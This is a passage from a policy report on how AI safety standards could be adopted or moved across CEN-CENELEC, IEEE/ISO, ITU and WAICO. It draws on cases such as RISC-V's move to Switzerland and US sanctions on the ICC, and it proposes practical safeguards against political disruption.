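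SC 42's standards don't get this double vote. CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*, dated 2018, says that JTC 1 standards come under both agreements but are permanently exempt from parallel voting. CENELEC's Technical Board decides case by case whether to start an adoption, so supporters of part (a) would have to win the ballot in SC 42, persuade the board, and then win a European vote.

The extra work could still be worthwhile because CENELEC members must publish a European standard unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, whereas IEC members may ignore an international standard. CEN-CENELEC could also strengthen the text while adopting it, for example by adding to SC 42's version of part (a) a ban on releasing a model that fails the provider's own criteria. Part (b) might be easier to pass in CEN-CENELEC, where the American and Chinese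 standards bodies have no vote. As with ISO/IEC 42001, though, adoption alone wouldn't bring a presumption of conformity.

### Turning an IEEE standard into an international one

IEEE standards can become ISO/IEC standards under a partnership agreement. ISO (2004) set out general terms for these partnerships, though each agreement may leave out some of the options. Under these terms, an ISO committee can accept a partner's published standard as a draft if a simple majority agrees that the subject needs an international standard and two-thirds of those voting find the text suitable. The draft then skips the ISO working group and goes to the enquiry ballot. A standard already in wide use can go directly to the final ballot, which lasts five months. The two organizations can also write a standard together, or ISO can leave the drafting to its partner.

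IEEE 7000, the standard on ethical concerns in system design, took the fast route. IEEE's committee wrote it under IEEE's own editorial rules, and JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) 24748-7000. The same route could suit part (a). A Chinese expert who had to stay out of a closed IEEE discussion could send comments on the draft through China's standards body at the enquiry stage. That is late to ask for major changes, and they would be almost impossible if the text went directly to the final ballot. Part (b) would still fail in Geneva if more than a quarter of the votes were against it.

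European recognition is a strong reason to seek adoption. Gilb's 2025 draft letter in *Current status of ISO/IEC/IEEE PSDO agreement* explains that the Commission won't fully cite a harmonised standard that requires readers to use an IEEE document, though it will accept references to ISO, IEC and ITU standards. His example is a European standard for Wi-Fi in the 6 GHz band, which referred to an IEEE standard that ISO hadn't adopted. Manufacturers had to pay notified bodies to approve their products, and ETSI had to revise the standard to avoid the reference. A European standard on external testing that relied on an IEEE procedure would have the same problem.

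Patents have blocked some adoptions. JD Supra's *ISO Halts Processing of IEEE Standards*, written by a critic of IEEE's patent policy, reports that in March 2023 JTC 1 asked that its telecommunications subcommittee not fast-track IEEE standards if a patent owner had refused to promise licences on IEEE's terms. IEEE 802 LMSC's *Submission of IEEE Standards to ISO for Adoption* confirms that adoption is unlikely if ISO can't obtain its own licensing assurances. The route still works for other standards. For example, a new edition of the Ethernet standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2026) 8802-3, entered its final ballot in March 2026. Anyone planning to have a test method adopted this way should ask early whether a company holds a patent on it.

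ISO's general terms also give a small role to the country where the partner has its legal seat, because ISO consults its national member there, which for IEEE is ANSI. If either side cancels the agreement, both must take steps to withdraw the standards published under it, unless they agree to keep them. If a country had written part (a) into its law by reference to such a standard, the text could then lose its international status.

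### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is an instruction set, the commands that software uses to control a chip, and any company can use it without paying a fee. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010, and a non-profit foundation incorporated in Delaware took over the standard in 2015.

By late 2019 the RISC-V Foundation had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if the foundation were incorporated outside the United States. South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reports that the board approved the move unanimously and that Redmond wouldn't name the members who had prompted it. The new body, RISC-V International, was a Swiss association by March 2020.

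Accounts of the motive for the move differ slightly. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says in *Sustaining Standards Leadership* that RISC-V International wanted to avoid possible breaches of US restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese members. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* says that no single country, company or event prompted the move. The foundation first mentioned moving in December 2018, five months before the Commerce Department listed Huawei, so the listing can't have started the discussion, though it probably made members' worries more urgent.

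The move took the organization itself out of direct American control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the Commerce Department can't stop a Swiss body from publishing its standards or admitting Chinese companies. Membership rose from 236 in 2019, by CSIS's count, to more than 4,600 in 2025. The move alone doesn't explain the growth, because RISC-V International introduced a more inclusive membership structure at the same time. Of its 24 top-tier members in 2025, 12 were Chinese and 9 were American.

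American members remained subject to American law. CSET sees restrictions on them as the US government's only clear option, and some politicians wanted to impose them. In November 2023, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about Chinese involvement in RISC-V. Their letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), mentioned the move to Switzerland. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, had called for requiring Americans to get an export licence before any work with Chinese organizations on RISC-V, The Standard's *US China tech war* reports. In April 2024, the department said it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in the group, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

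American technology stayed under US law too. US export controls still cover an unpublished Californian chip design when its owner shows it to a working group in Zurich. They already didn't cover the published specification when the foundation was in Delaware. RISC-V International says that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions". Its members gained some protection against future restrictions on the organization, and the confidence to keep investing.

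Relocating AI standards organizations would have a limited effect. ISO and IEC are already based in Switzerland, and NIST is part of the US government and can't leave. IEEE could move its registered seat, but it would still have American staff and many American members. Transferring the SC 42 secretariat from ANSI to another country's standards body would make more difference, since the people who circulate documents would then work under that country's law.

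Supporters of the example requirement could also found a Swiss association and bring its text to ISO and IEC later. RISC-V International has started to do this. In October 2025, JTC 1 agreed to let it submit specifications for adoption as ISO/IEC standards (Gallo, 2025, *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization*). JTC 1 first examined how open RISC-V International's membership was and how it voted, so an association of three or four AI developers would struggle to qualify. RISC-V also had the advantage that an instruction set, unlike a hazardous test item, doesn't need to stay secret.

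### Using a treaty body

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency in Geneva with 194 member states. Its headquarters agreement and a UN convention protect it from most lawsuits and keep Swiss authorities out of its premises and archives unless it consents. Switzerland must also ease the entry of government delegates, including technical experts on a delegation. ISO has neither immunity from lawsuits nor this help with entry. But ITU's immunity also means that a member government, unlike a national body in ISO, generally can't sue if it thinks ITU broke its own voting rules.

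Each state has one vote in ITU. Companies can join and propose texts, but governments decide on recommendations (ITU's name for its standards) with regulatory or policy implications. Under the usual procedure, any government at the approving meeting can block such a recommendation by opposing it. Part (b) would almost certainly have such implications, so the United States could block it alone, whereas in SC 42 it would need about 11 allies.

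Votes matter more in elections and at the assembly that sets the standards programme every four years. In 2022 the member states elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as secretary-general over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. Small countries can influence such contests, and large ones spend years seeking their support.

ITU's AI standards mainly cover telecoms networks, multimedia and applications such as health. It also organizes the AI for Good summits. A liaison officer keeps ITU informed about JTC 1, for example through ITU's *Report of the ISO/IEC JTC 1 Plenary (November 2025)* (2026), and the two bodies have jointly published some standards, including the one for JPEG images. ITU could therefore help to spread a finished version of part (a), but drafting one there would be difficult because its experience is in communications and few specialists in dangerous-capability testing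 attend.

**The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** is newer and has a broader purpose. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered there. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also reports the signing. An agreement of this kind usually takes effect only after enough signatories ratify it.

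Supporters argue that the present system leaves most countries out. President Xi Jinping called the organization an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, mainly for developing countries. That offer may be worth more than a vote in SC 42 to a government that can't afford to send experts there.

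The first objection to it is that China is the host. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the launch as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system, although the founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. The US government had already complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that Chinese companies were influencing international bodies, including ITU, to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It would probably object even more to a body in Shanghai. The leading American developers might then stay away, and a threshold for part (b) would mean little without their test results. The organization's stated aims are cooperation and governance, with no mention of technical standards, so it looks more useful for political support than for writing either part.

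### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Being based abroad under a treaty can protect an organization from its host country but still leave it exposed to a powerful third country. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, is a treaty body in The Hague, and the Netherlands grants it immunities. In February 2025, US President Trump signed an order authorizing sanctions on its officials because the court investigates citizens of countries that haven't accepted its jurisdiction.

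The measures reached people in The Hague through companies. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the British prosecutor, Karim Khan, had his bank accounts closed, and Microsoft cancelled his court email address. Microsoft denies that it stopped services to the court. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards. Courthouse News reports that some officials also lost accounts at banks outside the United States, and that some said the US had cancelled their children's visas. The banks and software suppliers acted because they were American or needed access to the American market, not because Dutch law required it.

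The sanctions had spread to eight of the court's 18 judges by the time of the International Bar Association's *IBA condemns the imposition of US sanctions on additional ICC judges*. On 18 August 2026 the United States added the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, and a Senegalese trial lawyer, and issued a new general licence (Willkie, *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the step as part of a campaign to "dismantle" the threat he believes the court poses to national sovereignty (Law Society of Ireland, *ICC's 'deep concern' at fresh US sanctions*, 2026). A week earlier, Human Rights Watch and several other organizations had challenged the sanctions in an American court (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026).

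A standards committee is a far less likely target of US sanctions, because it can't issue an arrest warrant and OFAC treats the drafting of standards much like publishing. Still, all three ways of moving the work leave the same weak points. ISO's staff need bank accounts, a Swiss association might keep its drafts on American servers, and ITU pays suppliers in many countries. Part (a) adds another weak point, because an outside evaluator under US sanctions would lose access to the American models it was supposed to test.

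### Cheaper safeguards

Most groups can reduce these risks without moving their work. Each measure below addresses a particular failure, and all are easier to agree on before a dispute begins.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Open meetings**, with notes allowed | Employees of a listed company have to leave technical discussions, as at IEEE in 2019 | The group can't discuss hazardous test items in public |
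| **Public archives**, with copies in two countries | Members lose drafts and records when a supplier closes an account | Confidential comments need separate storage |
| **A secretariat shared between two countries** | One country's law stops the staff from circulating documents or running a ballot | Either partner must be able to do the whole job alone |
| **Remote attendance**, with full speaking rights | A visa refusal keeps out an expert, as China said happened in Orlando in 2004 | Export controls still apply to what people show on screen |
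| **Publication** of a test method before the meeting | A participant needs a licence to share it with colleagues abroad | Publishing some methods would help attackers |

RISC-V International develops its specification on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, and releases the results under open licences. If the organization collapsed, its members could carry on from the published text. But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and in 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. A group that relies on GitHub should keep a complete copy of its work with a provider in another country.

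ISO already lets two national bodies run a committee together. It calls this twinning and intended it mainly to give members in developing countries experience. If ANSI twinned with the Kenyan or Brazilian body for SC 42, the partner's staff would need their own access to the documents and enough training to run a ballot. Otherwise an American legal problem would still stop the committee.

The group should write down objections raised in meetings and let absent members answer them before it settles a clause. An expert in Nairobi who joins a call at two in the morning may be allowed to speak but too tired to do it well. A second bank and a second email provider are also worth arranging in advance. Khan had to move to Proton, a Swiss email service, after he lost his account.
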